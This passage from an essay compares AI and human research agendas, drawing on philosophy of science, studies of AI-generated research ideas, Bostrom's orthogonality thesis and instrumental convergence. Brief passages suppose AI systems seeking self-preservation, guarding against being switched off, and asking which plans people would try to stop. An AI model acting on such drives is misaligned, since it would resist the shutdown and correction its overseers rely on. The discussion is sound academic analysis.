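The 1981 experiment also shows that search can lead people to questions they would not otherwise have asked. Wolfram had expected simple rules to produce simple behaviour, so he had no reason to ask why rule 30 looks random until he saw its output. In his later searches, he started with the question instead. In 2000 he looked for the simplest axiom from which all of elementary logic follows. The simplest one then known used nine operations. By listing the possibilities, he found one with six, which he says he could never have constructed himself.

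### How one answer leads to the next question

Kant observed that every answer drawn from experience "begets a fresh question, which likewise requires its answer" (quoted in Younis 2010). Rescher's *Question Dynamics* explains that this happens because an answer supplies presuppositions for questions that would not otherwise have arisen. For example, once chemists knew that atoms of the same element can have different masses, they could ask how much of each kind, or isotope, a rock contained. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he concludes that science will never end, because each answer adds a presupposition for at least one more open question.

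Answers also provide tools. In *A Philosophy of First Contact*, Simons describes the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's account of how things scientists once struggled to understand later become part of their equipment. Biologists now use isotopes to label molecules, for example. A community that had never studied isotopes would lack questions in biology as well as chemistry.

If each answer determines which questions come next, a small early difference can grow. Suppose two inquirers begin with the same question. Every answer opens two new questions, and each inquirer has time for only one, which it picks by tossing a coin. Once they pick differently, they never share another question. The chance that they have made all the same choices halves with each choice, so the average number of questions they share is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which stays below 2. After 20 choices, each has answered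 21 questions, and on average they have about two in common.

Two inquirers with similar tastes can still ask mostly different questions. Suppose both prefer the same branch at every fork and each takes it 90% of the time. Chance events, such as which instrument is free that week, might account for the other 10%. The two then agree on 82% of choices (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but they share only five or six of the 21 questions on average, because a single disagreement separates them for good.

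Inquirers may also start from different places. Simons quotes the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who imagined intelligent sea creatures with no experience of fire or crystals. Their science would begin with fluid mechanics, and the law relating a fluid's speed to its pressure would be as obvious to them as gravity is to us. Today's AI systems are trained on human writing, so they start much closer to human science.

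In real science, though, separate lines of research often rejoin. To allow for this, suppose that every question in the example is about either electricity or magnetism, and that what an inquirer can ask next depends only on how many of each kind it has answered. Someone who studied electricity and then magnetism would arrive at the same place as someone who studied them in the opposite order. After 20 choices, an inquirer can be in only 21 places, instead of more than a million. Two inquirers who choose by tossing coins now have a 12.5% chance of being in the same place, and on average they share about five of their 21 questions.

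Something similar happened in physics in 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a compass needle. People who had worked only on currents and people who had worked only on magnets could now arrive at the same question. But making the connection took work. Simons cites the historian Friedrich Steinle, who found that researchers at first lacked the concepts to state the new results in general terms.

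An inquirer can also go back to questions it passed over. If no paths rejoin, the example contains 2,097,151 questions up to the twentieth choice. An AI system fast enough to answer them all would cover every question on the human path, whichever path humans had taken, while humans would reach only 0.001% of the machine's questions. The order of discovery therefore matters most for inquirers too slow to go back, as people would be.

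### When research becomes cheap

The earlier rule for choosing questions compares a question's expected return with the resources needed to answer it. If an AI system can do the same research with fewer resources than people need, questions that weren't worth people's effort become worth pursuing, even if the system values the answers no more than people do.

There are probably many more minor questions than major ones, so if questions cost less to pursue, an agenda could include many more of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 questions are worth more than 100, 10,000 are worth more than 10, and 100,000 are worth more than 1, and that each has a 50% chance of success. If each question costs 50 to pursue, only the first 1,000 are worthwhile. If the cost falls to 5, 10,000 are worthwhile, and if it falls to 0.5, all 100,000 are. The original 1,000 then make up 1% of the agenda.

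Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, recalls that a typeset document was once evidence of considerable effort. Desktop publishing then made typesetting nearly free, and people now typeset even notices about lost cats. If machines made research similarly easy, they could answer an enormous number of questions that no human laboratory would have thought worth the trouble.

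The time and money that research takes are unlikely to fall equally in every field, however. An AI system might run a million simulations of a new alloy in a day, but a study of how childhood diet affects health at 40 will take decades whoever runs it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the related possibility that AI scientists, which often learn in domains where a computer can easily score success, will favour easily measured directions regardless of their worth. An AI system with limited resources might therefore put almost all its effort into the research that had become quickest and cheapest. The two agendas could then share many questions and still have a low effort-weighted overlap.

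### Predicting what scientists will take up

Nobody can give an example of a question that humans will never reach, because anyone who stated it would have reached it. Rescher adds that we can't count the gaps in our knowledge the way we can count the empty squares in a crossword. But researchers can estimate which questions people are likely to reach soon and then look at the ones left over.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, modelled which discoveries scientists are in a position to make. They define a discovery as the first published report that two things, such as a drug and a disease, are related. They built a network in which each paper links its authors to the materials and properties it mentions, then ran random walks through it. Each walk started at a property, moved to a paper that mentions it, then to an author or material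 from that paper, then to another paper involving that author or material, and so on. The walks imitate what a scientist might come across by reading papers and talking to colleagues. If walks from a property often reached a particular material, Sourati and Evans treated that pair as cognitively available.

In the first test, the model used only papers published before 2001 to pick 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties from about 100,000 compounds. By the end of 2018, about twice as many of its picks had proved correct as those of an earlier model based on the text of papers. When Sourati and Evans matched about 4,000 approved drugs to 100 diseases, the gain in precision was 43%. A version that ignored authors and followed only materials and properties still did much better than the text-based model on the energy materials, so some of the improvement didn't come from tracking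 authors. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in the papers had misled the text-based model.

The COVID-19 test is more directly about questions, because a prediction counted as correct if the drug or vaccine entered a clinical trial for the disease, whether or not it worked. The model had papers from before 2020, and within a year 36% to 38% of its picks had entered trials, compared with 10% for the text-based model. One pick was progesterone. Hardly any earlier work connected that hormone directly with coronaviruses, but the walks often passed between them through papers on immunology and on how diseases affect men and women differently.

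Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to find pairs that looked plausible but that few researchers were in a position to think of. The information scientist Don Swanson found such a pair in the 1980s. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood, and another showed that fish oil thins blood. Nobody working in either field had connected the two findings. Swanson guessed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and later experiments supported his guess.

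They gave the reversed model a setting from −1 to 1, where negative values favoured pairs close to many researchers and positive values avoided them. As the setting rose, scientists published fewer of the predicted discoveries, and for most properties they took longer to reach the ones they did publish. For COVID-19, scientists had published none of the discoveries predicted at settings above 0.4 by the time the study ended.

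Since people had never tested most of these pairs, Sourati and Evans scored them using established physical theory or data on how proteins interact, which they could do for about 45% of the properties. As the setting rose above zero, the share of predictions that scientists later published fell quickly, but the average score did not drop until the setting reached about 0.4. In the cases they examined, the average score rose above that of published discoveries before it fell. This suggests that scientists miss good candidates because of their position in the field, although a calculated score is weaker evidence than an experiment.

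It would be too strong to say that humans would never reach these pairs, because the follow-up lasted 18 years for most properties and about a year and a half for COVID-19. Sourati and Evans themselves write of hypotheses that people are unlikely to imagine until the distant future. The questions are unfamiliar only in their details, because each is about whether some material has some useful property, and scientists had long asked that about other materials.

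### The alien space of science

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole research directions. They collected 16,068 papers on large language models from major AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model broke each paper into short statements of its methods, and a clustering program grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". A paper contains 3.38 atoms on average, so they looked at combinations of three, of which there are 273 × 272 × 271 / 6 = 3,353,896.

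Artiles and colleagues gave each combination two scores. The first, coherence, measures how plausibly the three ideas could belong in one paper. They trained a small network on the atoms in existing papers to estimate how likely each atom was given the ones before it. The coherence score is the average logarithm of these probabilities. For example, if the network gives the three atoms probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, the score is about −2.3. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.01, the score is about −4.6, and the combination looks less like a real paper.

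The second score, availability, measures whether existing researchers are in a position to think of the combination. The team split the atoms in each author's papers into two parts and trained a pair of networks to match parts from the same author. The trained networks could then compare any new combination with the records of 39,791 authors. The score is the median similarity among the closest authors, rather than the highest, because a few people publish on almost everything. One of them could make a combination look available when no wider group was close to it.

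To test this score, the team used 2,779 authors who were absent from the training data because their first papers in the collection appeared in 2025. For each author, the team found three atoms that the person had used in separate papers but never together, and hid them. The networks ranked the right match above a wrong one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the authors' real 2025 papers, the figure was only 55% to 56%. The score gives some information about what people are likely to combine, but it is far from a reliable guide to what they can think of.

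The final ranking adds the coherence and availability scores, after putting them on the same scale and reversing availability so that unfamiliar combinations rank higher. A number called β sets the weight given to unavailability, from 0, where only coherence counts, to 1, where coherence doesn't count at all. Artiles and colleagues used 0.7 to choose their 300 "alien" ideas. Once they had trained the networks, ranking all 3,353,896 combinations took less than 15 minutes, while a person working full time and spending one minute on each would need about 28 years.

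They compared the result with ideas from two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model the full list of atoms and asked for new but feasible combinations, either in 300 separate requests or all at once. They also included 300 random combinations. The second column below estimates how many really different ideas each set contained, and the third gives the share of ideas with at least two atoms in common with another idea in the same set.

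| How the 300 ideas were chosen | Effective number of different ideas | Ideas with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Alien ranking | 225 | 51% |
| Claude, all at once | 198 | 82% |
| Gemini, all at once | 183 | 94% |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97 | 94% |
| Claude, separate requests | 57 | 96% |
| At random | 250 | 8% |

The language models mostly stayed closer to what existing researchers were likely to propose. The alien set shared almost no combinations with the models' sets (a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.2%). Variety is easy to get, as the random set shows, so quality matters more. Ten qualified people rated ten ideas from each of four sources. The alien ideas and Claude's both averaged 4.03 and the random ones 3.75, but a gap that small means little with so few ideas.

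The sources differed more after an automated system developed the same 40 ideas, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Another language model, GPT-5.5, compared the reports in pairs without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alien ideas had an average rank of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for Claude's, 0.50 for Gemini's and 0.30 for the random ones. When human experts judged some of the same pairs, GPT-5.5 agreed with them 68% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another. Two members of the team co-founded the work's funder, a company that develops commercial research tools.

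### What the papers of 2025 can and cannot confirm

Artiles and colleagues also checked whether the scores could predict real research. They rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible combinations of three. They then counted how many of the 10,000 highest-ranked combinations, fewer than 1% of the total, appeared in papers from 2025. Those papers contained 2,424 different combinations, 1,411 of which had not appeared in any earlier paper in the collection.

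| Weight on unavailability (β) | All combinations found | Never together before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |

Coherence alone found 762 combinations, 35.9 times what chance would give, but the three atoms in 733 of them had already appeared together in an earlier paper. The figure therefore mostly shows that researchers return to familiar combinations. Among strictly new combinations, the best result was 40, or 3.24 times chance, at a β of 0.4. One of the combinations that rose in the ranking belonged to *Judge Decoding*, a paper on making language models produce text faster. That combination ranked 1,489th on coherence alone and first when β was 0.5 or 0.6.

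All these successes are combinations that people reached within a year. The test therefore shows that the method can predict what humans will soon study, which is close to the opposite of finding questions they would never reach. A combination that nobody would think of for a century counts as a failure, and so does one that makes no sense. At a β of 0.6 the ranking did only slightly better than chance, and at 0.9 it had no successes. We would expect these results if the top combinations were out of researchers' reach, but also if they were worthless. Artiles and colleagues accept that one year is too short, and say the best test would be which of the ideas later prove productive.

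Researchers may avoid even a good combination because the work would be dangerous or unethical, and the method can't distinguish these ideas from ones they haven't thought of. It also uses publications to estimate what people can think of, so it misses abandoned projects and ideas they considered but never wrote up.

All the atoms come from human papers, so every one of the 3,353,896 combinations consists of ideas that people already have. The method can't produce a new concept. The list also isn't especially long for a whole research community. If the 39,791 authors divided it among themselves, each would have about 84 combinations. Combining six atoms at a time instead of three would give about 544 billion combinations, or nearly 14 million for each author.

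## What makes a question worth asking, and to whom

An author who received 84 of those combinations would still have to decide which of them, if any, deserved a year's work. Every inquirer has to choose, because there are far more answerable questions than anyone could pursue. Choosing takes a standard of significance, a way to tell which questions matter. If that standard comes from the inquirer's goals, and a machine's goals can differ from ours, then its research agenda can differ too.

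People and machines could understand all of each other's questions and still not care about them, just as a botanist and a historian of tax law usually don't pursue each other's questions.

### How questions inherit their importance

In *Regarding scientific significance*, Magnus (2008) imagines a researcher who counts every letter "e" in a university library. The methods could be faultless and the answer true, but the project would still be trivial. Science therefore looks for significant truths. Philip Kitcher argues that significance always depends on what some group of inquirers cares about.

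Kitcher's significance graphs show where a question's importance comes from. Each point on a graph stands for a question, a claim, a technique, a piece of equipment or a part of nature. An arrow means that the second point inherits significance from the first. Magnus gives the example of syphilis. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes it, researchers studied how the number of cases varied with climate and season. They hoped this might reveal the cause or suggest a treatment, which they cared about because they wanted people to be healthy. Once scientists found the bacterium, the arrows leading to the question about seasons disappeared, so the question no longer mattered even though it still had an answer.

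The question about seasons was instrumental, meaning that researchers asked it because the answer would help with some further goal. A final question is one that someone asks because they want the answer for its own sake. Magnus's example is a child who sees a fossil Tyrannosaurus in a museum and wonders what dinosaurs were like. The same question can be instrumental for a geologist who uses fossils to date rocks, and a question can also be both instrumental and final for one person. In *The Myth of Purity*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher describes researchers who clone mammals partly to understand how embryos develop and partly to breed better pigs.

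People with different interests can therefore work on the same question. Magnus points out that a community might fund sheep cloning for the sake of biology or ranching, or because its members find sheep interesting. Different goals can lead to different research agendas, but they don't have to.

Kitcher thinks the arrows ultimately start either from practical goals or from broad questions that people are naturally curious about, such as what the past was like. Both starting points depend on the inquirer.

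### The search for a standard that suits everyone

Kitcher once thought that scientific significance was unproblematic, but he now thinks it depends on people's interests. He takes seriously the alternative that science has a goal independent of those interests, such as finding the laws of nature or the most basic causes of events. *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown, 2010) explains that Kitcher asks why achieving each proposed goal would be so valuable, and finds no good answer that leaves out what people want.

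He compares science to map-making. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out hills, which makes it useful to passengers but not to hikers. No atlas could serve every purpose, because only the territory itself contains enough detail, and the territory isn't a map. Similarly, a complete list of truths would include the position of every pencil in Brown's office at every moment.

We can't rank truths by how many others they lead to, because most lines of research could lead to infinitely many. We would also first need to know which of the later truths were significant, since a truth that helps someone catalogue trivia leads only to more trivia.

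A better objection to Kitcher is that some questions matter to any inquirer because their answers explain or unify so much. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, accounts for falling apples, the tides and the orbits of moons. Kitcher replies that what counts as a good explanation depends on what someone wants explained. If we want to know why the numbers of boys and girls born follow a certain trend, an account of how natural selection acts on the sex ratio would help, but a complete physical and chemical account of every birth would not. He also argues that every truth features in infinitely many possible explanations, so we can't rank truths by counting the explanations they support.

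These replies show that there is no complete ranking of questions that everyone must accept, but they leave room for a partial one. Suppose one theory gives the times of high tide in every port, and another gives the same times for Dover alone. If both are equally easy to get and use, the first is at least as useful as the second, whatever someone plans to do with tide times. Magnus accepts that more knowledge is better than strictly less. So people and machines could agree on which of two questions is better when the answer to one includes the answer to the other. This would not help them choose between studying the tides and studying the cause of malaria, because neither answer includes the other, and the same is true of most choices in research.

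Even particle physics requires such a choice. Kitcher is willing to believe that its researchers are moved only by curiosity and that practical uses are remote. But the researchers use equipment, time and talent that could have gone to other questions, so whoever supports them has judged that the ultimate constituents of matter are more interesting than the alternatives.

Brown thinks curiosity is too weak to explain what makes a question worth asking. If we ask why it is valuable to know what dinosaurs were like, Kitcher can only reply that most people want to know and that those who don't are rather dull. Someone who thinks science should look for laws could defend that aim in the same way. Curiosity also varies among scientists. Salvador Luria, a Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist, admitted to little enthusiasm for the big problems of the universe or the early Earth.

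This is a good objection to the idea that all people share the same natural curiosity, but it makes significance depend even more on the inquirer, as does Brown's own account. Brown thinks research becomes significant when a problem interrupts a practice, and that its significance depends on how important the practice is and how badly the problem disrupts it. Even a slight doubt about the side effects of vaccines matters a great deal, because vaccination is so important. An AI system might have very different practices from people, such as keeping thousands of copies of itself in agreement. On Brown's account, it could then have different questions even if it shared all our values.

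### Interesting to whom?

Wolfram reaches a similar view from his work on simple programs. Since there are endless things to discover, something has to pick out the interesting ones, and he thinks only our choices can. In his words, "There's no abstract notion of 'interestingness'" that an AI could discover before we have chosen. He also thinks computational irreducibility prevents an AI from predicting what people will come to like, because we can't know what we'll like until we reach that point.

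One of Wolfram's examples comes from chemistry. Alkanes are molecules made of carbon and hydrogen, and a computer can list all the ways to arrange a given number of carbon atoms in them. There are 159 arrangements with 11 carbon atoms, and at least 42 of these were missing when he combined several registries of known chemicals. He thinks an unfamiliar alkane becomes interesting if its properties fit into the rest of human knowledge and technology.

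Which molecules occur naturally also influences what chemists study. Wolfram notes that the random reactions that produce alkanes in coal and petroleum tend to favour unbranched molecules. Any chemist who began with petroleum would encounter these early, whatever their interests. But this affects only where an inquiry starts, and a machine could list all 159 without looking at petroleum.

Wolfram is mainly concerned with what people will find interesting. He allows that a society of AIs might explore other directions. If so, his argument implies that their choices would make those directions interesting to them, and that we couldn't work out the result from the questions alone.

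### Could a very intelligent machine have other goals?

The two agendas might still match if all sufficiently intelligent beings ended up with the same goals. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that they need not. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent, however intelligent or unintelligent, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning one that it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

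His examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and one whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever. The first has one final question, and the second has an endless supply. A third machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it has no final questions.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He finds support in David Hume, who thought beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about dinosaurs without coming to care about them.

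But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He always prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. This may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging his life to get what he prefers. Similarly, a machine could do excellent physics while ignoring questions that every fully rational being ought to care about, if there are any.

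*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation of intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, intelligence has values built in, and a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips is highly unrealistic.

If this is also true of machines, they are less likely to have arbitrary goals, but they may not share ours. Needs such as food, warmth and the care of children shaped human learning, and a machine has none of these needs. Its values would reflect its own history. If it learned mostly from human writing, that history would include a great deal about human interests, though a system can learn what people want without wanting it too.

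The phrase "any final goal" also has a more technical problem. A commenter on *General purpose intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if a goal is a ranking of all possible states of the world, there are too many goals for any language to express. The commenter suggests claiming only that if an agent with some goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This weaker claim is enough for the argument about research agendas. Some people devote their lives to a single family of beetles, so a far more capable researcher with the same devotion should be possible.

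We can't tell from any of this which goals machines are likely to have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that developers can make a system extremely capable without settling its ultimate goals. Such a system might lack human curiosity, but its developers might also manage to give it that.

### The theorems with names

Some of the best evidence against Wolfram's view of interestingness comes from his own work. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) lists the theorems of basic logic, written with "and", "or" and "not", from the simplest upwards. Most of them are dull, and textbooks typically name only 14. One of the 14 is that "*p* and *p*" is equivalent to "*p*". The list also includes the longer theorem that "(*p* and *p*) and *p*" is equivalent to "*p*", which has no name and can be derived by using the shorter one twice.

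Wolfram found that 13 of the 14 named theorems are exactly the ones that can't be derived from theorems earlier in the list. The exception, the second of two distributive laws, at position 2,814, does follow from earlier theorems, but only by a long proof. A program that knew nothing about people or textbooks could therefore make nearly the same selection as the textbooks by marking each theorem that didn't follow from earlier ones. At least in this field, people seem to have named the theorems that gave them new information.

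The result depends partly on notation. Logicians can write all of basic logic with a single operation, Nand, where "*p* nand *q*" is false only when *p* and *q* are both true. Three of the named theorems then turn into one:

| Named theorem | Written with Nand |
|---|---|
| *p* and *p* = *p* | (*p* nand *p*) nand (*p* nand *p*) = *p* |
| *p* or *p* = *p* | (*p* nand *p*) nand (*p* nand *p*) = *p* |
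| not not *p* = *p* | (*p* nand *p*) nand (*p* nand *p*) = *p* |

When Wolfram applied his test to the Nand list, the last theorem to pass was the 539th. A machine that used Nand would thus single out a different set of theorems than logicians do. But in either notation, the theorems that pass the test are enough to derive all the others, so both sets lead to the same logic.

A more serious problem is that a short list of theorems is enough to prove the rest in basic logic, but not in most of mathematics. Gödel showed that no finite list of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic. If someone listed the truths of arithmetic from the simplest upwards, the test would therefore keep marking new ones forever, and an inquirer would have to choose among them. No program could apply the test reliably either, because no general method can decide whether one statement of arithmetic follows from others.

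Wolfram suggests that a theorem may also be interesting if it follows from simpler ones only by a long proof, which would bring back the missing distributive law, though someone would have to decide how long the proof must be. He also describes an important theorem as one that opens up a broad new area of the network of theorems, and he draws this network for Euclid's *Elements*. A machine could count the connections, but the network includes only the theorems that Euclid chose to state.

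Wolfram's claim that there is no interestingness to discover is therefore too strong. In a small, closed field, a machine could discover most of what people find interesting without asking them. In an open-ended field, though, the same test would leave the machine with infinitely many candidates. Mathematicians also look for qualities the test doesn't measure, such as elegance.

### Interest without human values

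The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a more general proposal, which he set out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He thinks that data are interesting while a learner is finding shorter ways to describe them. If *C*(old) is the number of bits a learner needs to store some data before it improves its model, and *C*(new) is the number it needs afterwards, its reward is

*r* = *C*(old) − *C*(new).

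Rule 30, Wolfram's pattern of black and white cells, is a simple example. Suppose a learner sees the fourth cell of 1,000 successive rows. At first it stores one bit for each cell, or 1,000 bits. It then detects that the cells alternate between white and black, and replaces them with an instruction to alternate 1,000 times. If the instruction takes 40 bits, the reward is 960. The table compares this with other cases, again with invented figures for the shorter descriptions.

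| What the learner sees | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth cells, for the first time | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Fourth cells, already knowing that they alternate | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1,000 coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Middle cells, without finding the rule | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Middle cells, and works out that rule 30 made them | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The formula doesn't mention people or anything they value. It also explains why both the obvious and the random are boring, since neither allows any progress. Simpler measures have trouble with randomness. Krenn and Champion describe AI agents that are rewarded for actions whose results they can't predict well, which helps them learn to play video games without using the score. But an agent rewarded only for failed predictions could watch television static forever. An agent rewarded for compression progress would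 soon stop watching, because static allows none.

The table also shows that the reward depends on the learner. The same 1,000 cells are worth 960 to a beginner and nothing to an expert. The middle cells are worth 900 to a learner that can find the rule and nothing to one that can't. So even if people and an AI system both followed Schmidhuber's formula, they would find different things interesting unless they had the same data, knowledge and ability.

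If their data stayed fixed, part of the difference would be timing. A learner that shortened the description from 1,000 bits to 500, and later to 40, would earn 500 and then 460. The total would be 960 whatever steps it took from 1,000 to 40. Two learners that started and ended with the same descriptions would therefore earn the same total, even if they were never interested in the same thing at the same time.

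Human interest also seems to depend on ability. Krenn and Champion cite a standard account in psychology, which holds that people find something interesting when it is new and complex but they feel able to understand it. If so, an AI system with greater understanding could be interested in things too complicated to interest us. Krenn and Champion doubt that anyone fully knows what makes something interesting. In a project called SciMuse, more than a hundred research group leaders rated over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, and the researchers still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

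Schmidhuber's proposal shows that a machine could have interests without having human values. Other intelligent machines might not share those interests, because compressing data is itself a goal, and they might not have it. The machine that counts sand would try to compress data only if that helped it count.

### Paperclips, patterns and people

A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips would ask a question only if the answer could change what it does. Suppose its factories make 1,000,000 paperclips a day, and a new process has a 20% chance of making 1,500,000 and an 80% chance of making 800,000. Without research, it would keep the old process, because the new one would make 940,000 on average. If it could find out first, it would switch only when the new process was better, and would make 1,100,000 on average. The answer is therefore worth 100,000 paperclips a day.

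The paperclip system would probably study much of the same physics and engineering that people do, since agents with different goals often need the same means. It would have no reason to ask what colour Tyrannosaurus was, because no answer would change how it ran its factories. It would also stop earlier than people do, once further precision made no difference to its output. A physicist may still wonder why the electron has its particular mass long after engineers have all the decimal places they need.

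A system motivated by Schmidhuber's formula would keep working as long as it was finding new patterns. It might pursue the physicist's question, but it wouldn't favor useful patterns over useless ones. Suppose it has 10,000,000 bits of records from malaria patients, and a year of work would shorten them by 5%, which is 500,000 bits, or about 57 an hour. It also has an archive of patterns produced by unknown simple programs. Each pattern takes up 1,000,000 bits, and an hour's work is usually enough to replace it with a 1,000-bit program. That saves 999,000 bits, so the system would leave the malaria records for last.

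If the machine's builders replaced its archive with telescopes and DNA sequencers, its questions would look much more like those of human scientists, at least those driven by curiosity. But it would still study the malaria parasite only as a source of patterns, and would not ask how to make a cheaper drug.

A system might come to ask human questions by taking on human interests, which could mean two different things. The system might itself become curious about dinosaurs, as people are. Or it might want people to get the answers they want, in which case the questions we ask for their own sake would be a means to an end for it. If everyone stopped caring about dinosaurs, only the first system would keep asking about them.

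Someone would have to decide whose interests guide machine science. Kitcher imagines an ideal procedure for deciding what a community should study, in which people explain their interests to one another, experts describe the possible projects, and everyone votes. Magnus doubts that the procedure has a definite result for interests that come from curiosity, because what people are curious about depends on how they hear about it and, as teachers know, can depend on whether they hear about it before or after lunch.

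Human interests also change as people learn more. Magnus notes that Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton thought alchemy was important, so a machine that had permanently copied the interests of their time might still be working on it. In *Organizing Inquiry*, Kitcher warns that any measure of the value of knowledge will reflect the ideas of those who devise it, who may later judge the results quite differently. A machine could update its interests as ours changed, but its own discoveries would then be helping to change ours.

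A machine that wanted exactly what we want could still have very different instrumental questions, because these depend on what an inquirer already knows. The discovery of the bacterium that causes syphilis changed which questions would help researchers find a treatment, even if they wanted one just as much as before. A system that shared our wish to cure Alzheimer's disease but knew far more about the brain might find that many of our current questions about it are like the one about syphilis and the seasons.

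## Why agents with different goals would need much of the same knowledge

A machine with no interest in curing Alzheimer's disease would still need electricity, materials, computer chips, a way to predict what will happen next, and protection from anyone who might switch it off. People need most of these things too, so human and machine research could overlap a great deal even if people and machines had completely different final goals.

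The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named four resources that help with almost any goal: space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work).

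Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he says the robot would want more computing power, better search algorithms, and money for chess books and tutors. He also expects such systems to want better sensors and new ways of using the resources they already have, such as fusion power. So a robot that cares only about chess could have a reason to study plasma physics. It might also study data compression, which *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) traces to a drive for efficiency.

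Bostrom coined the term "instrumental convergence" for his thesis that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants better technology or more resources has to learn some physics, chemistry and engineering, and an agent that wants to survive has to learn about other agents.

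The same reasoning works in reverse. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who comes across a huge alien structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the pipes carried materials and the cables carried energy without knowing whether the aliens were making cars or computers. They could also guess that the builders had once asked which materials conduct electricity without losing energy.

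The argument applies only to goals that are large enough. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the milk.

### Three agents and seventeen questions

Imagine three AI systems. One wants to cure as many diseases as possible, another wants to prove as many theorems as possible, and the third wants to make as many umbrellas as possible. Here are ten questions that each of them might need to answer:

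| Question | Diseases | Theorems | Umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can a power station produce cheaper electricity? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| How can a chip do more calculations with the same energy? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Which search methods find good solutions fastest? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| What would keep intruders out of the system's computers? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| How often will floods and earthquakes hit its buildings? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
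| Which of its plans would people try to stop? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| How can a factory make long-chain molecules cheaply? | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Why do some cancers return after treatment? | ✓ | | |
| How does the malaria parasite evade the immune system? | ✓ | | |
| Which drugs are harmful in combination? | ✓ | | |
| Are there infinitely many twin primes? | | ✓ | |
| Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? | | ✓ | |
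| Is there an odd perfect number? | | ✓ | |
| Does each digit appear equally often in pi? | | ✓ | |
| Which shape of rib survives the strongest wind? | | | ✓ |
| Which fabric sheds water fastest? | | | ✓ |
| How many openings can a hinge survive? | | | ✓ |

Six of the questions are on all three lists, even though none of the systems gives any weight to the others' goals. The disease and umbrella systems also share the question about long-chain molecules, because insulin and nylon are both long chains of smaller units. Those two systems have seven questions in common out of thirteen distinct ones, a Jaccard overlap of 54%. The theorem system has six in common with each of the others, out of fourteen, or 43%.

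These percentages depend on how long the lists are. Each list could run to thousands of questions, and most of the extra ones would probably be about tumours, primes or hinges. If each list had 1,000 questions and all three shared 60 of them, the overlap would be only 6%. The questions in the table are also quite broad. The theorem system could put its computers next to a power station in a desert, while the disease system needs electricity in hospitals, so they might need different kinds of power station.

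Human researchers work on versions of all seventeen questions, including the one about hinges. People have so many different goals that they may often already be studying the practical questions of a machine with a single goal. Such a machine is much less likely to study the practical questions people have; only one of the three systems, for example, would study malaria.

### How much knowledge is enough

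Bostrom's thesis is about things that raise an agent's chances of success, but it matters how much they raise them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. If any increase in probability were enough, almost every fact would be useful to almost everyone, even the number of times the letter "e" appears in a library, because knowing it could help someone win a bet.

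Decision theory offers a stricter test, the same one used to value the paperclip system's question about its factories. Under this test, information is worth the amount by which it improves the expected result of an agent's best decision.

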